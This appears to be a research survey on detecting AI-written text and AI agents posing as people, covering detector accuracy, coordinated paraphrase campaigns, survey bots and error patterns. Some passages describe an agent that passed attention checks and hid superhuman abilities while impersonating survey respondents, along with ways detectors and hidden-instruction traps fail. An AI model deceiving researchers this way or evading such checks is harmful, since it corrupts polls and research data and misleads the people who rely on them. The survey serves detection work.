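Raters may also favour conventional phrasing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that, even between equally correct answers, they tend to prefer those that are more probable under a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on ratings. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still push towards conventional phrasing. If raters at different companies share this preference, it could also help explain why the companies' models converge, though Jiang and colleagues suggest other causes, such as overlapping training data. Further training can reverse the narrowing. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on suitable examples brought the variety of a model's output closer to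 that of the target texts, whether it had started too low or too high.

### Groups of accounts with shared phrasing

The simplest way to find accounts run by one operator is to look for identical posts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) used this method on Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese part of X, treating accounts as coordinated when several of them repeatedly posted identical wording. The method can find only operators who copy and paste.

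In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured what happens when a language model rewords every message. They took real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels and added artificial campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels that spread invented stories among ordinary posts. Because they had written the campaigns, they knew which channels were part of one.

Matching identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but when each channel posted its own paraphrase, the AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53. Matching shared words and two-word phrases did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for most reworded campaigns whose stories contained distinctive names. Comparing meaning through embeddings worked best, with an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign in which each channel pushed the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

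Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. With one vague message per channel per day, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 when each channel wrote in its own adopted voice. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the campaign channels that used adopted voices, the detector had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another were most at risk, because their posts are in fact alike.

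The researchers then replaced the genuine channels with simulated ones written by a language model, and every detector failed. The simulated channels scored about 40 times higher on similarity than the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Moltbook may have a similar problem, since 34.1% of the messages in Holtz's data were exact duplicates of popular templates. Shared phrasing is most useful for detecting agents when most of the other accounts belong to people who write for themselves.

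### Short texts

Most detectors were designed for passages of several hundred words, but the comments in Goyal and colleagues' data averaged 74 words on Moltbook and 45 on Reddit. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested how much text length affects detection, using machine text from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At each length, they set each detector's cut-off to flag about 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it flagged.

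| Length in tokens | Found by average surprisal | Found by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, average surprisal was no better than flagging texts at random.

A cut-off chosen for long texts can also produce many more false alarms on short ones, because an average over a few tokens fluctuates more. If the cut-off gives a false alarm rate of α at length n₀, the expected rate at length n is

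1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off in standard deviations, or 1.645 for a rate of 5%. Going from 200 tokens to 10 multiplies z by √0.05, or about 0.22, which gives 0.37. About 36% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Janga and Zhan measured 29.4% for Binoculars.

The formula assumes that the average score of human text doesn't change with length. This held for Binoculars but not for average surprisal, which was 58% higher for human passages of 10 tokens than for those of 200, probably because the first words of a passage have little context to make them predictable. The detector treats high surprisal as a sign of human writing, so the false alarm rate fell to 1.0%, but it also missed nearly all the machine text.

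Using separate cut-offs for texts of different lengths helps. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector for Kazakh that wrongly flagged 26.9% of human texts as machine-written when they were shortened to 50 words. Training on shorter texts and adjusting the cut-off for length reduced this to 1.3%, while the detector still caught 67.3% of machine-written excerpts.

Detectors trained for one narrow task can work with very little text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a classifier reached an AUC of 0.87 with 25 characters of scientific writing and 0.97 with 100. The researchers trained a separate version for each length, also on scientific writing. That would hardly be feasible for a forum with thousands of topics. Combining several comments from one account may be more practical, if the same author wrote them all.

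### New models, edited text and borrowed styles

Newer models are often harder to detect, but not always. *DetectZoo* (2026) measured average likelihood on text from five models. On one of its two test sets, the AUC was 0.89 for GPT-3.5, 0.70 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.97 for Llama 3. Among Shan and colleagues' eight models, GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest to tell from people. Classifiers using stylistic features were right 79% of the time for its texts and more than 90% of the time for each of the others.

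*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used language models from three generations as detectors. Newer models were better detectors, but text from the newest generation was the hardest to classify. The average F1 across all detectors was 0.74 for text by Llama 3.3 70B and 0.64 for text by Claude Opus 4.7.

Editing with AI leaves different traces from writing with it. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, producing more than 270,000 versions. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy of word frequencies, whereas generating text with AI raises it. Style features therefore separated edited texts from generated ones fairly well, but were much worse at separating edited texts from untouched ones.

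*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) followed texts through successive stages of AI editing. GPT-5.4, used as a detector, had an accuracy of 99.7% on the original human essays but only 59.8% by the fourth stage. Claude Haiku's accuracy was only 53.2% even on unedited human-written abstracts.

Detecting AI text is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what counts as AI text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded every edit while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, some alone but most with help from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The same text could count as human or AI depending on whether the definition was based on the whole document, single sentences or the purpose of the help. Detectors often did well under one definition and poorly under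 another.

A model asked to write like a particular person changes its style only partly. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing. The models came close to the person's style in news and email but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where people write less formally. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that each model kept a style distinct from those of human authors and other models. Authors who wrote consistently from one text to the next were easier to imitate, whether or not their style was unusual.

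### Non-native writers

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers the surprisal of their text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

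The researchers also showed that word choice could cause the errors. When ChatGPT replaced words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might use, false alarms dropped sharply, so an honest student could avoid suspicion by using AI. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, false alarms rose.

Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, responded that non-native writers had a significantly higher false alarm rate only in texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin has an interest in that finding, but the finding fits the evidence that short texts are harder to judge.

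The largest later test suggests that the problem depends on the detector. For *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim obtained 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers from an editing company, each with a version that a native speaker had edited. To measure false alarms, they used documents from 2018 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT. Four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the originals. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, DivEye 0.4% and Binoculars 0.0%.

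A detector that flags almost everything probably has a badly placed cut-off rather than a specific bias against non-native writers, and the study had no comparison group of native writers. A flag rate near zero doesn't prove that a detector is good, because these documents contained no AI text and a detector that never flags anything would also score zero.

The edited versions are more informative, because the author and content stay the same while the English becomes more native. Editing reduced the false-alarm rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on the collection of the same name, from 16.7% to 7.6%, as would be expected if detectors simply penalised non-native English. But it raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6%. Park and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond to polished academic style as well as to who or what wrote the text. A school or website can't assume that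 a detector is fair to non-native writers because another one is, and would have to test it on texts by the people whose writing it will check.

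## Stable preferences and uniform answers

Many surveys and experiments record no text, only choices, such as a number on a scale or an amount of money. One choice reveals little about who made it, but a set of choices can be too consistent in two ways. One respondent may contradict themselves less often than people do, which a researcher can check from that respondent's answers alone if there are enough of them. Or a group of supposedly different people may answer the same question too much alike. Either can happen without the other. For example, copies of one model may all give the same self-contradictory set of answers.

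### Testing choices for contradictions

Economists look for contradictions in people's choices by changing prices. Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for fruit. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. In each week, the basket bought in the other week would have cost only $8. If more fruit is always better, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

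A shopper who bought 6 apples and 2 pears in the first week, then 2 apples and 6 pears in the second, would not have contradicted themselves. Each basket would have cost $14 in the other week, so the shopper never turned down one for the other.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including chains in which someone picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. According to Afriat's theorem, as stated in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), choices obey GARP if and only if they could all have come from maximising one utility function, which gives every basket a score that rises with the amount of each good.

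Because one small slip is enough to break the axiom, researchers usually report how badly the choices break it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines the usual measure, the critical cost efficiency index, by shrinking every budget to a fraction e of its size. Choosing basket x at prices p then counts as preferring it to basket y only if

p · y ≤ e (p · x)

where p · x is the cost of x at those prices. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. In the fruit example, shrinking the $10 budgets to $8 is just enough, because the shopper could no longer have bought the other basket with money to spare. The index is therefore 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

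A person can score 1 without much thought, whatever the prices, by always spending half the money on each fruit or by buying only apples. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the participant is a machine.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, with different prices each time. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

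With the original wording, 81 to 95 of the 100 runs in each version contained no contradiction. The researchers then changed how they stated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", without changing the budgets. In another variation, they replaced the free choice with a list of 11 options. The table gives the average index.

| Choice between | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
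|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, but the averages differed by less than 0.04, too little to classify one respondent with any confidence. Its response to prices was more distinctive. The rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5 and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people. A correlation of −1 would mean always buying relatively less of a good as its relative price rose.

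Both changes in presentation also made people less consistent, but the model's scores fell further. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 used familiar patterns, such as splitting 50-50 when the wording was unusual and choosing the first or last option from a list. A strict 50-50 split would have scored 1, so that pattern can't fully explain the drop. The same model looked unusually consistent or unusually inconsistent depending on how the researchers stated the price.

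This suggests a better test than asking one question many times. A researcher could present the same choice in two forms and check whether the answer changes more than people's answers do. But Chen and colleagues compared averages and didn't try to classify individual respondents. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so newer models would need their own measurements.

Turning up the randomness of GPT-3.5's output did not noticeably change its consistency, although it widened the range of some of its preferences. Telling the model to answer as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate also made no difference to its consistency, whereas among people, scores differ between demographic groups.

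### Chatbots in economic games

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly students, in six games that economists use to study trust, fairness and risk. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 played every role 30 times. In the dictator game, where one player divides money with another who has no say, GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time. People's choices varied much more, and a substantial share of people kept everything, which neither model ever did.

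The researchers then repeatedly drew one choice by GPT-4 and one by a random person, and checked which was more common among people. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's choice was more common 45.2% of the time and the person's 31.3%; the rest were ties. GPT-4 passed this test because it tended to make typical choices. Mei and colleagues point out that a player who always made the most common choice could never lose, but that an observer who knew how both groups played would identify that player.

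Evidence from matching answers grows quickly with the number of accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people split the money evenly and a certain model always does. One even split multiplies the odds that the player is the model by 1/0.4, or 2.5. Ten even splits from ten accounts multiply the odds that all ten run on the model, rather than belong to ten unconnected people, by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The observer has to choose the ten accounts before seeing their answers, because any large crowd includes ten people who split evenly.

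Mei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one model with a crowd is unfair in one respect. GPT-4's choices came from a single player asked 30 times, while most of the people played once. One person asked 30 times might vary just as little. But a crowd is the right comparison if accounts claim to be different people.

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to models from five companies, using the versions available in July 2024. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 each cooperated in all 50 runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated in 60% of its runs, compared with 45% of people. Claude's choices varied more in a game where players open boxes for money and lose everything if one contains a bomb. It opened fewer than 50 boxes in 44% of runs and more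 than 50 in 46%.

Several of the models also resembled one another. Xie and colleagues measured how far, on average, choices would have to shift to turn one distribution into another. This distance was about 4 between Llama and Mistral but more than 20 between either of them and people. Gemini was roughly as far from the other models as from people. Accounts that run on different models may therefore look alike, depending on the models.

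These narrow choices weren't always consistent across games. Gemini often split the money evenly in the dictator game, but when the other player could reject the offer, it often offered $90 or more out of $100. Xie and colleagues scored how much each player's apparent concern for the partner's payoff changed from game to game, so a higher score means less consistency. People scored 0.114, Mistral 0.108 and Claude 0.143. Claude's higher score is more striking because the human figure pools thousands of people with different values.

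The models in these experiments are old, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found in 2026 that identical agents still clustered on one strategy.

### Two panels with the same average

The same clustering can distort a survey even when its averages look normal. Suppose two panels answer a question on a seven-point scale and both average 4.5, but the standard deviation is 1.8 in the first panel and 0.6 in the second. The first panel's variance is then nine times the second's. Answers in the first panel span the whole scale, while those in the second are spread roughly as if 19 out of 20 respondents had chosen 4 or 5 and the rest 3 or 6. No single answer in the second panel is suspicious, because many people in the first also chose 4 or 5.

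Smaller panels need a larger difference in variance to reach statistical significance. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, chance alone would rarely make one variance more than about 1.8 times the other with 50 people in each panel. With five in each, the usual threshold for significance is a ratio of about 9.6, so even a ninefold difference falls just short.

A narrow spread can also have an ordinary explanation. Perhaps most people agree on the question, or everyone on the second panel came from one profession. As with similar wording, a narrow spread means little without a human baseline, and a new question doesn't have one.

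Mixed panels are even harder to detect. If respondents like those in the second panel replaced a fifth of the first, the variance would be 0.8 × 3.24 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 2.66. The standard deviation would fall only from 1.8 to 1.63, which few researchers would notice.

Simulated respondents tend to resemble the second panel. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that their answers can follow broad human patterns but vary less than people's answers do. Assigning each respondent a persona, an invented identity with an age, income and so on, helps only partly. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier study that compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Most models moved closer to a group's views when told to answer as a member of it, but only modestly. *Simulating Public Opinion* attributes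 the small shift to the personas, which contained demographic facts but no attitudes or moral views.

### An agent that answered surveys

Personas worked well enough in the best-known demonstration of an AI agent posing as a survey respondent. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that took on a new persona for each survey and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch simple bots and people who aren't reading. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed superhuman abilities, such as reciting the US Constitution.

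Westwood's main conclusion is that researchers can no longer assume a coherent respondent is human. The AI-generated answers fitted the personas closely. Average rent rose from $591 a month for the poorest personas to $2,154 for the richest, and personas over 65 reported spending no time at their children's sports events because the children had grown up. But Westwood also lists "unnaturally perfect logical consistency" among the clues that might reveal AI agents.

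One sign of it was a very high Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items go together. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 1 if each respondent gives the same answer to all items, and 0 if the items are unrelated. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, the agent's alpha was 0.99, so a persona's answer to one item almost determined its answers to the rest.

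However, alpha can't detect when respondents answer alike. On a scale measuring the wish to see society thrown into chaos, the 300 personas averaged 1.14 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, because the agent rejected nearly every item. These were the most uniform answers, but they had the lowest alpha, 0.49, because alpha depends on differences between respondents.

Some answers were also too uniform within a group. For example, none of the personas under 30 owned a home, although some real people that age do.

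Measuring the spread of answers isn't always enough to detect an agent, as a question about military strikes shows. Westwood compared the agent's answers with those of people in a 2019 study. When the target was not a democracy, 22.8% of people neither favoured nor opposed a strike, but only 0.7% of the agent's answers took this middle option. When the target was a democracy, the figures were 20.1% and zero. Yet the agent's answers were slightly more spread out than people's. When the target was not a democracy, the standard deviations on the five-point scale, calculated from the published percentages, were about 1.33 for the agent and 1.27 for people. A test for low variance would have missed the agent, but a chart of the answers would have shown how few were in the middle.

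Westwood did not survey a matching group of people, so it isn't clear how unusual most of these patterns are. To save time, Westwood also took the answers in the main experiments directly from the model, without running the software that enters them into a survey page. Those experiments therefore don't show whether the agent's typing or pointer movements would have exposed it.

Westwood expects uniform answers to expose a sample made up entirely of agents told to favour one side, but not a few such agents among many people. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. In the invented panel, replacing 3% of respondents with ones that answer uniformly would lower the standard deviation only from 1.80 to 1.78.

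### How common are such agents?

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey after a person gives it the link. To do damage at scale, they say, it would also have to join a survey company's panel, keep up an identity there for months and pass checks that compare members with one another. The distinction is sound, and Westwood didn't test the harder task. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Westwood published the code for generating and analysing the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse, although Rothschild and colleagues complain that the code was withheld.

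Some responses that look automated come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who traced suspected bots to people abroad who knew little English and were answering surveys for money.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on prevalence so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published in October. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of agent and to respondents from seven online platforms. Five tests worked well, together flagging 2.4% of the people tested in person and every run by three commercial agents (Atlas, Comet and Manus) given simple instructions.

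Across the platforms, the share of participants who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than that of the people tested in person. These figures don't measure the share of AI agents, because people at home can also fail by pasting text or looking up answers, which the supervised group could not easily do.

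The most effective test checked how answers were entered, regardless of their content. It flagged unusually fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes, or pasting that didn't fit human habits, and it flagged none of the 211 people. Several tests of the kind Westwood's agent had passed were useless because agents rarely failed them or too many people did.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the flagged respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, averaging 2.47 compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing the flagged respondents lowered Mechanical Turk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person. The higher ratings may have come from people rather than agents, since people who use AI for surveys would presumably approve of it too.

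The Prolific-funded study that Retraction Watch reported on also found that Mechanical Turk was the outlier, but the suspicious responses there were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers gave three chatbots the same survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The lead author concluded that the suspicious responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Researchers who discard the least consistent respondents may therefore remove scripted bots and careless people but keep AI agents.

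Open surveys, which anyone with the link can answer, are more exposed to AI-generated responses than managed panels are. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey from September 2025 that received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The count alone was reason for suspicion, because they had expected about 60 in total.

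### The proposed checks

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM pollution" to mean any influence of language models on data that should come from people. A participant may ask a chatbot for help with some answers or leave the whole study to an agent. Participants who don't use AI may also behave differently because they suspect that others are using it.

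The researchers propose checks that include recording typing and pointer movements, running text detectors on written answers, and hiding instructions in the page that software reads but people don't see. Agents may learn to imitate human behaviour or ignore hidden instructions, and commercial text detectors are opaque and may fail on new models. The researchers therefore recommend combining several checks.

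The 2025 version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, gives more detail on the researchers' own experience, which shows how little the checks can overlap. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added other checks. A hidden instruction caught 16 participants (1.6%), but only two of them also had a low score on reCAPTCHA v3, a Google tool that rates how likely a visitor is to be a bot.

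A few other participants passed the hidden-instruction check, had perfect reCAPTCHA scores and never tried to paste anything, but gave identical nonsensical answers. Only comparing answers across participants revealed them. The 2025 version therefore advises researchers to compare all submissions after a study and look for repetition, high similarity and uniform formatting.

Comparing respondents' answers can't establish that an agent took the survey. If twenty people each ask the same chatbot for help with one question, their answers to it may be as alike as those of twenty agents, even though they answered every other question themselves.

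## Errors and the route to an answer

Tests and puzzles have wrong answers, unlike opinion questions, so an observer can also compare which questions respondents miss and how they reach their answers. A total score doesn't show either of these. For example, two students can both score 70% when one misses the questions that need algebra and the other misses those with diagrams. They can also reach the same right answer differently, one by working it out and the other by ruling out the alternatives.

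Students and chatbots with similar scores on a 22-question chemistry test differed in which questions they got right. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. On average, the students answered 71% of the questions correctly and the chatbots 76%. But on one question, 92% of the students and only 48% of the chatbot runs were correct, and on another, 43% of the students and 92% of the chatbot runs were.

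The researchers then compared students and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test. Ten of the 22 questions still showed a clear difference, with four easier for the chatbots and six harder.

### Error consistency

How often two solvers agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two solvers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right.

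Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. If the solvers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

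A value of 0 means the solvers share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

Suppose two solvers each get 80 out of 100 questions right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 92 questions, the error consistency is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. They disagree on eight questions, so 16 of each solver's 20 mistakes are on the same questions, compared with four expected by chance. If they had no mistakes in common, they would agree on only 60 questions and the value would be −0.25.

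Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people averaged 0.33, while two networks with quite different designs reached 0.71. Each of these networks scored only about 0.07 when compared with people. *LAION-C* (2025), which used different pictures, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 when comparing more recent networks with people.

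Error consistency is less useful when one solver is much better than the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy limits how high the value can go. If one solver is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, they must disagree on at least 15% of the questions. The expected agreement is 0.77, so the error consistency can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23 = 0.35, even if the weaker solver misses every question that the stronger one misses. A low value for a strong agent and an average person may therefore reflect only a difference in skill. If neither solver makes mistakes, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

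The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that counts only identical answers and can also use the probability the model gave each option. Suppose the questions in the 80% example have four options, and the two solvers pick the same wrong option on 12 of the 16 questions they both miss. They give identical answers to 88 questions. The expected share falls to 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, because two unrelated wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The adjusted value is also about 0.65, down from 0.75.

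### Different models, the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both missed a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

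Two models from the same company matched more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For this reason, a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, although 98.4% of them got a correct answer from at least one model. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

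However, random guessing is a low baseline. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, so people who miss a question may also often choose the same one. Models can also match because they share a habit, such as choosing the first option when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such habits when it compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 hard science questions. The two still matched more often than expected, but with only 12 shared wrong answers, the difference was not statistically significant.

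Two other studies allow a comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on other questions. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), two human raters and three models judged what had gone wrong for students in the same 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a chance-corrected scale like the one above, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, while the two raters agreed at about 0.59. The models' agreement with the raters' final joint judgement was between 0.52 and 0.60. Two raters are very few, but the result suggests that models share some errors that people don't.

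Models also judge similarly what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate the difficulty of exam questions, and their estimates were closer to one another than to the difficulty students experienced.

Mistakes are more useful for detecting a group of agents than a single agent. A person could have given any one of the wrong answers, and a strong agent gives few of them. An agent that is right 95% of the time averages one mistake on a 20-question test. A group makes more mistakes in total, and an observer can check whether its members chose the same wrong answers. Suppose that two people who miss the same question pick the same wrong option half the time, while two models do so 87% of the time. If two accounts miss the same ten questions, the probability that their wrong answers match on all ten is about 0.1% for two unrelated people and 25% for two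 models.

Running the accounts on models from different companies may not hide them, because those models share many mistakes. In economic games, however, the choices of a mixture of agent configurations varied nearly as much as people's. A class of students may also share a misconception they learned from the same teacher, so the observer needs to know how often people with the same background give matching wrong answers.

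### Judging a single answer sheet

An observer can judge a single respondent by comparing their mistakes with the usual order of difficulty. Most people who answer a hard question correctly also get the easy ones right. Suppose a test has five questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, and someone answers only the second, third and fifth correctly. In four pairs of questions, this respondent missed the easier one and got the harder one right. The maximum number of such pairs with three right answers is six, so the normalised score is 4/6, or 0.67. Someone with three right answers would normally have got the three easiest questions right, which gives a score of 0.

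*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) used this and three related measures on the same chemistry test and on part of a university entrance exam. The study mixed the students' answer sheets with those of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which took both tests 20 times. On all four measures, the chatbots' answers departed significantly more from the expected order than the students' did.

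The method needs only a record of right and wrong answers, but it takes about 20 questions. It becomes weaker as AI use spreads, because the chatbots' answers then help determine which questions count as easy. A significant difference between groups doesn't establish the false alarm rate, and some students also have unusual gaps in their knowledge.

### Where people slip

Psychologists have described many patterns in people's mistakes. In memory tests, for example, people tend to forget the middle of a list. Someone who reads the digits 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, 3 once and types them from memory is more likely to forget the 4, or swap it with the 1, than to forget the 7 or the 3. A language model that still has the digits in its input can copy them, so a digit's position may not affect whether the model gets it right.

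Conflicting information also causes slips. In the Stroop task, when a word names a different colour from its ink, people slow down and sometimes say the word by mistake. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes how this conflict disturbs people less if the previous word conflicted with its ink colour too.

People often change strategy after a loss. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly draw cards from four decks that differ in risk and reward. Many stay with a deck after a win and switch after a loss, even though one card is weak evidence about a deck. Psychologists call this "win-stay, lose-shift" and measure it by how often a player switches after wins and after losses.

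Typing slips follow the layout of the keyboard. A person who misses the T is likely to hit R or Y, and may swap two letters when one hand gets ahead of the other. A language model produces text without pressing keys, so there is no reason to expect its spelling mistakes to involve neighbouring keys. The kind of slip may therefore be more informative than the number of deletions, which did not separate agents from students in Wang and colleagues' typing data.

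### Thirty tasks

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patterns could tell agents from people. They assembled 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, each with at most ten trials and lasting less than a minute. They recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept the data from 97. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed the whole set 50 times. The agents received a screenshot for each trial and replied with an action, which Playwright carried out in the browser.

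For each task, the researchers recorded one overall result, such as accuracy or points, and usually several process features, which measure how a participant did the task. In list recall, these included accuracy at the beginning, middle and end of the list and how often two items changed places. In the gambling task, they included how often a participant switched decks after a loss.

The agents' results did not differ significantly from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks, where the median difference was 0.08 standard deviations. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on the process features and another on the overall result alone. The table gives the mean AUC.

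| Tasks | Result alone | Process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with equal performance | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with unequal performance | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The 0.55 is low by design, because agents and people had the same results on these tasks. More importantly, the process features worked equally well on both sets of tasks, so they didn't depend on the agents doing better or worse than people.

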